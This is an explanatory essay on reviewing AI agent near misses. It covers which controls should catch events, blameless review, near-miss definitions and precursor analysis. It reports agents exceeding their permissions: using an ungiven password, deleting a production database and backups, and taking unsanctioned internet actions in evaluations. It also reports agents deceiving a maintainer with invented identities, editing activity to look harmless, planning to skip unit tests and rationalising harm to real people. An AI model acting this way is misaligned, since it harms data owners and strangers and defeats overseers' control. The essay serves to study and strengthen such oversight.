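# Post-incident review of AI agent near misses: which control should have caught the event?

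## What a post-incident review is, and what an AI agent adds to it

A post-incident review is a structured inquiry into what happened when something went wrong or nearly did, why it happened, and what to change. Aviation, medicine, nuclear power and software engineering each have their own version. AI agents are AI models connected to software tools and left to work through many steps with little supervision. Companies that build or use them now need a version too, and the older ones only partly fit.

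Suppose a small company asks an agent to clear out old test databases. The password for the test system has expired, so the agent searches the project's files, finds another password and logs in with it. That password opens the live customer database. The agent has already written the command to delete it when a colleague, who has walked over to ask about something else, sees the database's name on the screen and stops the run. This is a near miss, an event that could foreseeably have done harm but did not.

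The company can now ask who made a mistake. An engineer left a live password in a file, a manager let the agent run unattended, and the agent used a password that nobody had given it. The company can also ask what caused the event, and it will find a chain of causes that includes the expired password, the one left in the file, a loosely worded task, and a model that keeps going when something blocks it. Or it can ask which control should have caught the event. A control is any safeguard, technical or human, meant to prevent, detect, stop or limit an unwanted event. To answer this question, the reviewers check whether that password needed the power to delete live data, whether a deletion required a second person's approval, and whether anybody got an alert when an unfamiliar program logged in. Each answer points to something the company can build, repair or move. The colleague does not count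 as a control, because nobody had asked her to watch, and on another afternoon she would have stayed at her desk.

Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, criticises the first two questions. Huang argues that reviewers of agent failures keep asking who handed over too much authority, and would rather they ask exactly what the person authorised. People approve a task in ordinary words, but the software checks single operations, and the damage shows up in the combined outcome of many operations. In the invented case, a user asked to approve each command might well have approved the file search and the login, since both looked harmless. Reviewers who find that an approval step existed therefore still have to ask whether it covered what went wrong.

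In its *Debriefing Facilitation Guide* (2016), the online marketplace Etsy says it believes traditional root-cause analysis makes it difficult to learn from mistakes. Google still uses the term. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company reviews its outages, has senior engineers check whether the root cause in a draft is deep enough. The disagreement is partly about wording, since Google allows for several root causes and, like Etsy, wants its engineers to look beyond the actions of the last person involved. Asking which control should have caught the event avoids some of this disagreement. Reviewers don't have to decide which step was the root cause, because a working safeguard at any step would have been enough to stop the event.

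### The stages of a review

The stages of a review have different names in different fields, but their order is much the same. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* lists notification and a decision to investigate, fact gathering, analysis, a final report, and work to get the recommendations adopted. These stages overlap. For example, investigators may be analysing the weather while they wait for the log books.

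Google advises teams to define what triggers a review before anything happens. Its common triggers are downtime that users notice, any data loss, intervention by the on-call engineer, slow resolution, and a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person found the problem manually. The invented case would meet the monitoring trigger, but not the data-loss trigger, because the data survived. A company whose triggers all depend on damage will rarely review a near miss unless someone requests it, and Google lets anyone with a stake in the event do so.

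Next, responders must preserve the records. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the common reference for computer security teams. Its *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) calls for them to protect the integrity and provenance of incident data, meaning that the data is unaltered and its source is known. Responders should also record their own actions. NIST acknowledges that preserving records can conflict with getting a service running again. When an agent is involved, there is more to preserve. In October 2026 NIST and two other US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published ten voluntary practices for incidents in the training and testing of advanced agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident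 practices*, operators should keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the environment it ran in, as far as an investigation needs them.

The reviewers build a timeline from the records. NIST asks for the sequence of events and the systems involved in each. In *Learning from Failure at Etsy* (Kitchen Soap), John Allspaw also wants the engineers who were there to describe what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected, and what they had assumed. A list of commands would show that the agent logged in to the live database, but not that the engineer believed there was no live password on that machine, which is probably the more useful fact.

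The review team then draws findings from the timeline and uses them to choose corrective actions, the changes that the company makes because of the review. At Google, the senior engineers who read the draft also judge whether the action plan is appropriate and whether the fixes have the right priority. Somebody should be able to check later whether an action was done, so "Give the agent an account that cannot delete live data" is a better action than "Take more care with passwords."

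In the last stage, follow-up, NTSB staff stay in touch with the organizations that receive their recommendations and track whether the recommendations are adopted. For agents, the October practices add that operators should confirm before restart that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work.

Fields differ on how long a review should take. The NTSB tries to finish within 12 to 24 months. The international rule for air accidents is a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within 12 months if possible, according to *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* from ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency. NIST used to treat the review as a separate phase after recovery, which made sense when most incidents were over in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and NIST wants lessons shared as soon as a team identifies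 them. The case for this faster pace is stronger when an agent will be back at work the next morning.

### Blameless review

Post-incident review grew out of accident investigation, where investigators deliberately separated learning from punishment. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the sole objective of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The NTSB likewise lets the police or the FBI take the lead if an accident turns out to be a criminal act.

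Software teams adopted the idea as the blameless postmortem. A postmortem is the written record of an incident, its causes and the follow-up. Google traces the blameless approach to healthcare and avionics. In a post that Etsy (2016) dates to 2012, Allspaw argues that engineers stop giving details if their company punishes those who make mistakes. Managers then know less about how the work is really done, so weak spots stay hidden and errors become more likely. Blameless therefore means that people can give a full account without fear of punishment. They must still give that account, and Allspaw expects them to help with the repair. Google asks postmortem writers to assume that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had.

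It is harder to say how well this works. Google credits its postmortem culture with fewer outages but gives no figures, so the case rests mostly on the argument about incentives, which is a good one.

The assumption of good faith applies fully to the people around an agent, since the engineer who left the password in the file has the same reasons to keep quiet as any other engineer. It does not carry over to the agent itself. Assuming good faith does not make a model more candid, and it could prejudge whether the model misread its task or worked around a limit it had correctly understood, which the review has to find out. Google also holds that one can fix systems and processes but not people, whereas a developer can retrain a model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI doing something similar after failures in internal use. The company worked on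 the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend), and it also built new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control. Working only on the model would have repeated the old habit of correcting whoever was at fault without changing the conditions around them.

### Agents, tools, permissions and sandboxes

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the parts that turn one into an agent. The model receives standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt), the user's task, and the results of its earlier steps, then writes the next step. A surrounding program, the scaffolding, converts that step into a tool call, runs it, and returns the result to the model, which writes another step. A tool is anything through which the agent can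 act, such as a browser, a coding environment, or an email or bank account.

A permission is what the system will technically let the agent do with a tool. "Do not touch live data" in the prompt is an instruction, which the agent may forget, misread or override. Giving the agent an account with no right to delete live data limits its permissions, and that limit holds whatever the model writes, provided that somebody has set it up correctly. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that an agent may also have permission to use a tool in ways its task does not authorise. For example, a purchasing agent authorised only to compare offers may also be able to place an order. Ezell and colleagues count excess access among the causes of incidents. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports a real incident similar to the invented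 case above, in which an agent at the software firm PocketOS encountered mismatched credentials and then deleted a production database and its backups. The chief executive said that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation.

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to isolate an agent from other systems so that its mistakes don't affect them. Developers train and test agents in sandboxes, and some products also run customers' agents in them.

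### What changes when the software is an agent

The October practices define a kind of incident in which the AI system is the source, unlike an ordinary security incident, in which a computer system is the target. The agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies call this an "SI control incident" (the Trump administration says "super intelligence", or SI, for AI). Their definition excludes actions that an attacker induced, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. Ezell and colleagues include such cases and treat the hostile text as one contributing factor. The broader definition seems more practical for a review of controls, since the same excess permission can allow both kinds of event.

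An ordinary program follows a path that a programmer wrote, so a reviewer can find the line that ran. An agent works out its steps as it goes, which means nobody could have placed a control at every step in advance. Ezell and colleagues therefore look for three kinds of cause. System factors lie in the model's training, prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors lie in the task, the tools and the available information. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent perceived, understood, decided or acted, and they are closest to the event but arise from the other two. In the invented case, the agent's error was to assume that because a password worked, it had permission to use it. The file that held the password was a contextual factor, and training that rewards finishing the task may have been a system factor. Longer runs make the problem worse because, as OpenAI observes, a persistent model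 has more opportunities to take an unwanted action.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. Huang describes a Meta researcher whose email agent began deleting messages in bulk. She sent it stop commands from her phone, but it kept deleting until she killed the process by hand. A reviewer who lists "a human was watching" as a control should therefore also establish whether that person had time to act and a way to stop the agent even if it didn't follow commands.

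Rerunning a task gives weaker evidence with an AI agent than with most software. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, on the same workshop, notes that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. If an agent tries to access the live database in one run out of 50, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in 20 reruns is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about two in three. A reviewer would need about 150 reruns to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the problem at least once. A company that installs a new safeguard and sees no trouble in a few reruns has therefore learned very little about whether the safeguard works.

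Finally, an agent may work around a control. The October practices tell operators to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. An agent may do this without anything like malice, because the shortcut leads to its goal. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which one of OpenAI's agents planned, in its written reasoning, to pass by skipping the unit tests, the small automatic checks on a program's parts. For the review, this means that a barrier good enough to stop a slip may be too weak to stop an agent searching for a way past it, and that closing the one gap an agent used may only lead the next run to use another gap nearby.

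### Testing and deployment

Many of the best-documented cases come from laboratories. In training, developers use a model's attempts at tasks to adjust its weights. In testing, or evaluation, a developer or an outside body checks what the model can do by giving it tasks. In deployment, people use it for real work. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions in training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates that the true number is above 80.

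This does not mean that deployed agents behave better. IT Brew cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65 per cent of enterprises reported at least one harmful incident involving an agent. That figure depends on what each firm chose to count, but it does not suggest that such incidents are rare. Public records of incidents in deployment lack detail. The databases rely on voluntary reports, and Ezell and colleagues find that these usually omit sensitive material such as the agent's reasoning.

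Failure rates from tests are a poor guide to failure rates in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 evaluation runs in July 2026, about 8 per cent, and no resulting harm. Eurasia Review warns against reading this as a failure rate for commercial products, because the testers had allowed internet access and disabled some of the provider's safeguards to bring out the agents' full abilities. The same caution applies to findings about controls, since reviewers can't conclude that a safeguard failed if the evaluator had switched it off.

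Responsibility also differs between labs and customers. A lab that owns the model, the sandbox and the monitor can change all of them after a review. A customer who rents an agent controls its permissions and holds the logs from their own systems, but the vendor often holds the record of the run.

The mechanism does carry over from tests to real use. If an agent in a test finds a stray password and uses it, a stray password in a company's files is also a hazard, however likely or unlikely an agent is to use it. The tests also did not always stay contained. By TechRadar's count, about half of the 30 or so disclosed cases reached an outside party. In Anthropic's incidents, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines on the live internet while the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

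The opposite error is also possible. OpenAI's long-running model had been through the company's pre-deployment evaluations, but limited internal use by staff doing real work revealed failures those evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on what it had seen.

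## Near misses and what they say about risk

A near miss can be reviewed only if someone recognises it as one, and fields define the term differently. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, and the National Safety Council define it as an unplanned event that caused no injury, illness or damage but could have done, such as a brick falling from a scaffold onto an empty pavement. In medicine, the World Health Organization's *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009) reserves the term for an incident that did not reach the patient. The wrong drug noticed by a nurse on the tray is therefore a near miss, while one that the patient swallows without harm is a "no harm incident". In aviation, ICAO's Annex 13 uses likelihood to define a related category, the serious incident, as one whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident.

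NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published on 16 October 2026, gives the reference definition of a near miss for AI agents. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an SI control incident, although one was imminent or could reasonably have been foreseen. The agencies define an incident as significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits, whether or not those actions affect anyone outside.

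This draws the line where the agent exceeds its limits, well before any harm. In the invented case of the test databases, the agent logged in with a password that nobody had given it. If that login counts as significant, the company has already had a control incident by the time the colleague reaches the desk, even though no data is lost. A near miss in the agencies' sense would come earlier, for example if the agent tried the password and the server refused it. A near miss can also occur without any misbehaviour by an agent, as when an engineer discovers that the alarm on the live database has been off for a week.

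Operators largely decide for themselves what counts as "significant". NIST, NSA and CISA ask each organization to set its own indicators, criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, and they list severity scoring among the areas for future work. Until a common scale exists, two labs can classify the same event differently, so a reader could learn very little from comparing their near-miss counts.

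### Actions that an adversary caused

The agencies' definition excludes attacks such as prompt injection (hidden instructions in what an agent reads) and backdoored models (models deliberately given a hidden behaviour), both named in a footnote. The agencies consider an action instructed if an adversarial source directed it, so they do not treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident. An injection that almost worked is therefore not a control near miss either.

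NIST's slides for its May 2026 workshop separated attacks on AI systems from harm that results from an AI's use or failure. MeriTalk reports that the agency may split its main incident guidance along similar lines, with one part for cybersecurity incidents and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Security teams already know how to look for intruders, and a lab that wants to know how often its model departs from a task on its own has good reason to exclude attacks from the count.

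Responders, however, often don't know which kind of event they have. An alert may show that an agent used an unfamiliar password at 2 a.m. To find out whether a hidden instruction prompted it, somebody has to go through everything the agent read beforehand, and some of those pages may have changed since. The security executive writing in TechRadar considers companies that an agent might hit, and calls the exclusion a blind spot for them. Such a company has even less evidence, because it can see what the agent did to its systems but not what the agent had read.

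The exclusion makes sense for sorting finished cases, but using it to decide whether to open a review would be a mistake, because the review is usually what shows whether the exclusion applies. A team can immediately record that a password gave access to more than it should have, and wait until someone has read the logs to decide whether the agent was following instructions.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July runs

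The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new models can do by giving agents hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one such challenge with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

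Code review exists so that a maintainer can reject bad code, so the open-source project's control worked. It was not AISI's control, because the maintainer was an outsider whom nobody at the institute had warned or asked for help. So was the member of the public who suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. A useful test is whether the operator can give a reason to expect the same protection next time. AISI could give none for these two people, and it says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

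AISI's own monitoring detected the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, but it had begun on 25 July. The monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff were reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. However, the alert came from general security monitoring, which was not designed to watch evaluations as they ran. Detection was also partly due to chance. The agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions, and without those restrictions its behaviour might have gone unnoticed for longer.

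AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's systems. That is good news about those runs, but it is hardly evidence that the sandbox is strong, since no agent tested it.

The clearest candidate for the control that should have caught the event is a restriction on where the agents could connect. AISI had given them open internet access so that they could download tools, although it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. A faulty task prompt also contributed, because in a number of runs it led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, since some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed.

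AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then tightened internet access, added monitoring during runs and reassessed how it designs the tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of the work, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026). In a later post, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, a standard under which the maintainer's refusal does not count in the institute's favour.

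These runs also show that an event's classification depends on the definition used. Under the workplace definition, the code submission was a near miss, because it could have done damage but did none. By analogy with medicine, it was a no-harm incident, because it reached a real person. For the agencies, it would be a control incident, but only because their definition includes the word "implicit", since nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way or deceive people.

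One episode is hard to classify. An agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. No operator told them to do this, but in a sense the first agent did. The agencies' footnote doesn't make clear whether an agent in the same test can be an adversarial source.

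The model's intent stayed unclear even after months of study. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other providers. A reviewer who reads "these people are simulated" in an agent's reasoning therefore can't assume that the event was an honest misunderstanding. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even though the intent is unclear.

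### Do near misses predict accidents?

Companies record near misses mostly because they expect them to warn of something worse. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he proposed that in a group of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers drew the figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that reducing the number of no-injury accidents would reduce major injuries in proportion.

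Heinrich's numbers have not held up well. In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), the safety engineer Fred Manuele went through the successive editions of Heinrich's book and noted that nobody can check the original records and that Heinrich's description of what he had counted changed over time. Other studies produced different ratios. In 1969 Frank Bird, working from about 1.75 million accident reports, arrived at one serious injury for every 10 minor ones, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. A fixed ratio would also require fatal accidents to rise and fall with less serious ones, but Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen (1998) found that they did not in Finnish construction.

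A ratio can mislead if it treats all near misses as equally dangerous. Suppose a warehouse records 600 near misses a year, of which 595 are people tripping over cables and five are forklift trucks narrowly missing someone. If one trip in 100,000 would kill someone, and one forklift event in 50, taping down every cable would remove 99 per cent of the near misses but only about 6 per cent of the expected deaths. BP made a similar mistake before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. A panel chaired by James Baker later found that BP had taken its improving record on personal injuries as a sign that the refinery's processes were safe.

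A more modest claim, the common-cause hypothesis, has fared better. It holds that near misses and accidents of a given type have the same causes, whatever the ratio between them. (This differs from common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several controls at once.) In *Accident versus near miss causation*, Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf (2004) argued that researchers had confused the hypothesis with the ratio and so had never properly tested it. They compared the causes of British railway events at three levels of consequence (injury or death, damage, and near miss). Only three of 21 types of cause appeared in significantly different proportions across the levels, which they called qualified support for the hypothesis. The evidence comes from one industry and one way of coding causes, but it tests the hypothesis itself rather than the ratio.

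For someone reviewing agents, a near miss is therefore worth studying for how it happened. A thousand blocked attempts to open a forbidden web page may be like the cables, while a single agent that finds a working administrator password may be like the forklift. Near misses are also hard to count. Most of AISI's 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent, so they were not separate incidents. A reviewer could enter them in a triangle as 19 events, 10 runs or a handful of behaviours, and get a different forecast each time.

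### Mistaking a lucky escape for safety

Even when the causes are the same, people may draw the wrong lesson. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked participants, including NASA staff and students, to judge a fictional manager of an unmanned spacecraft project. Under time pressure, he had skipped a peer review and had not investigated a possible design flaw. Everyone read about the same decisions with one of three endings: the mission went smoothly, the flaw caused a problem but the craft survived only because of how it happened to be aligned with the sun, or the craft was lost.

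Participants rated the manager about as well after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, and worse after the loss. His decisions had been identical, so the ratings followed the outcome. In a second experiment, participants decided whether to keep driving a Mars rover when a storm threatened. Those who had learned of earlier drives through such conditions without damage made the riskier choice more often, because they felt the danger was smaller.

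Surviving a danger is some evidence that the danger is small, but usually not much. Suppose a team can't tell whether a storm disables a rover one time in 10 or four times in 10, and thinks the two equally likely. Its estimate of the risk is 25 per cent. After one storm without damage, the chance that the lower figure is right rises from 50 to 60 per cent by Bayes' rule, and the estimate falls to 22 per cent. If the storm also revealed a flaw that nobody knew about, the estimate should go up.

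With Matthew Cronin, they later tested the objection more directly. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), they varied the stated probability of storm damage and found that information about near misses still strongly affected whether people chose to evacuate. Their 2012 paper, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, offers a remedy. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen became less careful, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

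Participants in these studies mostly made hypothetical choices with nothing at stake, so the results don't show how large the effect is inside a real company. They do suggest that the wording of a near-miss report matters. "The maintainer rejected the code and no harm resulted" and "only a stranger's refusal kept the code out of a public project" describe the same event, but the second is more likely to get a control changed.

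### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost part of the water supply that carries heat away from its reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam, as it should, but then stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. The emergency pumps started automatically. But the operators were watching the water level in one tank, which was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into it. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the pumps. After about 20 minutes they realised that the valve was open and closed a backup valve on the same pipe. The reactor had been at only 9 per cent power, and its core was not damaged.

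On 28 March 1979 the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor also made by Babcock & Wilcox. This one was running at 97 per cent power. The relief valve stuck open again, and the operators again trusted the water level and cut back the pumps. Nobody closed the backup valve for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

The presidential commission under John Kemeny, which reported in October 1979, traced what happened to the earlier warning. Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote in November 1977 that operators needed better instructions about when to leave the pumps running. His colleague Bert Dunn pressed the point in February 1978, warning that the Davis-Besse event could well have uncovered and damaged the core if the plant had been at full power. Another department worried that the new instructions would cause a different problem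 by filling the system completely with water. It asked a third group about this and waited months for a reply. The operators at Three Mile Island had still received no new instructions by the day of the accident.

The regulator did little better. James Creswell, an inspector at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), spent months raising concerns about Davis-Besse but reached two NRC commissioners only in the week before the accident. By then, this type of valve had stuck open nine times in the manufacturer's plants.

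The lesson from Davis-Besse didn't spread, partly because of how people had described the event. They focused mostly on the valve, which a plant could repair. Other plants needed to know that trained operators had turned off a working safeguard because a gauge misled them, and repairing the valve didn't address that problem. The good outcome, which was due largely to the reactor's low power, also made the lesson easier to overlook.

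The NRC was receiving thousands of event reports a year, and the one from Davis-Besse stands out mainly because of the accident that followed. Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known, makes missing the memo look more negligent than it probably was. The NRC had no way to rank the reports by how close each event had come to an accident.

### How close was it?

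The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run the Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979. A precursor is an event that went part of the way along the path to an accident. For each candidate, analysts start with a model of the plant that lists the combinations of failures that would damage the core. They set the failure probability of anything that failed to 1, and leave anything that worked at its ordinary probability of failing, as though they didn't know it had worked. The result is the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the event would have ended in core damage, given the failures that had already occurred.

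An event qualifies as a precursor at a probability of one in a million or more. At one in 1,000 or more, it is a "significant" precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress. To exclude routine shutdowns, the NRC also requires an event that disturbs a running plant to score at least as high as a standard case in which the plant trips and permanently loses its normal feedwater and condenser cooling.

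Analysts can also score a weakness that nothing has yet exposed, by multiplying the increase in yearly risk by how long the weakness lasted. If a broken pump raises a plant's risk of core damage from one in 100,000 a year to five in 100,000, and goes unnoticed for three months, the added risk is four in 100,000 times a quarter of a year, or one in 100,000. The broken pump counts as a precursor even though no accident had begun. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the same plant, found that acid had eaten a cavity through most of the thickness of the reactor vessel's steel lid. Nothing had burst, but the NRC put the added probability of core damage at about six in 1,000.

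A simplified version of the 1977 event, with invented numbers, shows how the calculation works. The loss of water supply and the stuck valve both happened, so each has a probability of 1. The core could still be saved if the operators found the open valve in time or the emergency pumps kept running. If the operators miss the valve one time in 10, the pumps are off one time in 10, and the two failures are independent, the chance of core damage is 0.1 times 0.1, or one in 100. That is 10 times the threshold for a significant precursor, even though the operators found the valve in the actual event.

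But the two are not independent. Operators who haven't noticed the open valve are the ones most likely to misread the water level and cut the pumps. If they do so in eight out of 10 such cases, the chance of both is 0.1 times 0.8, or 8 per cent. That is eight times as high as if the two were independent, even though no extra equipment has failed. Most of the skill in precursor analysis is in finding such links.

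Risk estimates based on near misses are open to dispute, even with decades of plant data. The programme's first report, by Joseph Minarick and Carl Kukielka (1982), identified 169 precursors between 1969 and 1979 and estimated the rate of severe core damage over that period at roughly two to five per 1,000 reactor-years. The industry's safety institute thought this estimate was far too high. The ranking of events is probably more reliable than any single figure.

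### The numbers that agents lack

Applied to AISI's most serious case, the same method would assign the code submission a probability of 1 and treat the maintainer's refusal as uncertain. It would then require estimates of how often a maintainer under that kind of pressure would accept the code, and how often AISI's monitoring would fail to raise the alarm before anybody ran it. Nobody has measured either rate. A single refusal is compatible with a maintainer giving in 1% of the time or 50% of the time.

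An agent can also try again after a failed attempt, which the reactor model doesn't account for because it assumes that a pump either starts or doesn't. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent in this incident edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success and the agent made 10 independent attempts, it would succeed at least once about 65 per cent of the time. A control's failure rate therefore means little unless we also know how many attempts the agent gets.

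Such events began in 10 of 122 runs overall, but the rate differed widely between models. AISI's figures imply nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5 (21 per cent), one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of 44 for the other five models combined. The runs were also not independent, because later agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind.

Perhaps the largest gap is in evidence on how often controls fail together. If a company uses one model as its agent and a closely related model to check the agent's work, both may accept the same bad justification, much as the same operators missed the valve and cut the pumps. Multiplying the two models' separate error rates would then greatly understate the chance that both fail. Estimating how strongly their failures are linked would take many recorded cases in which both had the chance to fail, and public incident reports rarely contain enough detail.

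Reactors also change more slowly than AI models. A valve's failure rate stays useful for years, but a lab may replace its model within months, and AISI's experience with open internet access shows how quickly an old judgment can become outdated. The AI industry also lacks an agreed equivalent of core damage, and there is no common scale yet for comparing bad outcomes such as a deleted database, a leaked password and a deceived stranger.

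Some of the missing numbers can be estimated. Simulated reruns like those of Järviniemi and colleagues can show how often a given model attempts a given action, although a model may behave differently when it believes it is in a simulation. Operators can measure how often a monitor misses staged misbehaviour. In the meantime, a reviewer can lay out the sequence without probabilities and mark each control as failed, tested and held, or never tested. For the code submission in July, this would show that the only AISI control left between the agent and the project's users was a general traffic alarm.

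## Controls and the ways they fail

Reviewers need a list of controls before they can mark each one as failed, held or untested, and it isn't always obvious what belongs on the list. A control can prevent, detect, stop or limit an unwanted event, or restore what the event destroyed. Reviewers should write down which of these the company was relying on each control to do. For instance, a log of every database command lets an engineer reconstruct a deletion afterwards but doesn't stop one.

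The company in the invented case had several controls to choose from. Account permissions can prevent an agent from deleting live data, and network limits can keep it away from machines outside its task. An approval step holds a risky command until a person agrees to it. A monitor, either a set of rules or a second model, detects suspicious commands, and alert handling covers who reads the warnings and what they do next. A shutdown mechanism stops the run. Backups restore the data unless the agent deletes them too, as the one at PocketOS did. CISA (2026) recommends a similar mix for companies adopting agents, including restricted access, layered defences, identity management and continuous monitoring, in guidance issued with the NSA and agencies from four other countries.

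Security teams have traditionally put prevention first. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) argues for stronger detection, because staff can't foresee everything an AI system will do once it is running. It rates systems on observability (how far staff can follow the system's decisions and data in real time) and controllability (how far they can contain its effects). Staff who have only observability can recognise trouble but can't intervene, like the Meta researcher whose email agent kept deleting after she told it to stop. When staff can control a system but not observe it, they can't find the cause of a problem and tend to shut down more than they need to.

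Some of these safeguards work only in combination. A monitor helps stop a bad run only if somebody reads the alert and can end it. Suppose the monitor flags nine bad runs in 10, somebody reads nine alerts in 10 in time, and the shutdown works nine times in 10. Together they stop 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, of bad runs. A reviewer should therefore treat them as one control with three parts, because counting them as three would make the company look much better protected than it is.

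### Barrier analysis, Swiss cheese and the bow-tie

Safety engineers often call controls barriers, and the simplest way to review them is barrier analysis. *Barriers and Root Cause Analysis* (2025) describes it as a brainstorm in which the team lists the barriers that failed, those that nobody used and those that did not exist. Barriers can be technical or administrative, and administrative barriers cover both what individuals do and how the organization works. The team needn't worry at first about which list a barrier belongs on. In the invented case, the company might have a password vault that the engineer hadn't used and no alert on the live database. The method is quick and makes reviewers consider controls that didn't exist, but a list doesn't show which barriers depended on each other.

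The best-known picture of failing barriers is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces it to 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes to represent an organization's defences and Reason added holes. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air-safety investigation bureau, later suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese.

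In *Human error*, Reason (2000) describes each defence as a slice with holes that keep opening, shutting and moving. An accident can usually happen only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. Some holes come from active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which are weaknesses left by earlier decisions, such as inadequate training or postponed maintenance. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues describe four levels at which to look for holes: the unsafe act itself, the conditions that preceded it, supervision, and the wider organization.

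A reviewer who follows Reason asks what caused each hole in the defenses and traces those causes up through the organization. In the hypothetical case, the agent's login resembles an active failure, and the latent condition may be that nobody was responsible for removing old passwords. Reason thought latent conditions were the better target because a company can find them before an accident, but it can hardly predict a particular slip.

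Reviewers can go too far in pursuing causes remote from the event. Larouzee and Le Coze recount that Reason himself wondered in 1997 whether investigators had done so, and that other researchers later warned of a witch-hunt for "latent offenders". The Swiss cheese diagram is also less clear than it looks. In 2005 Thomas Perneger surveyed health professionals who said they were comfortable with the model. Only about half read the arrow through the holes as a path to an accident, and only 30 per cent identified an active error as one of the holes. Few chose adding a barrier as a way to improve safety. A review team that draws the diagram should therefore write down what its slices and holes stand for.

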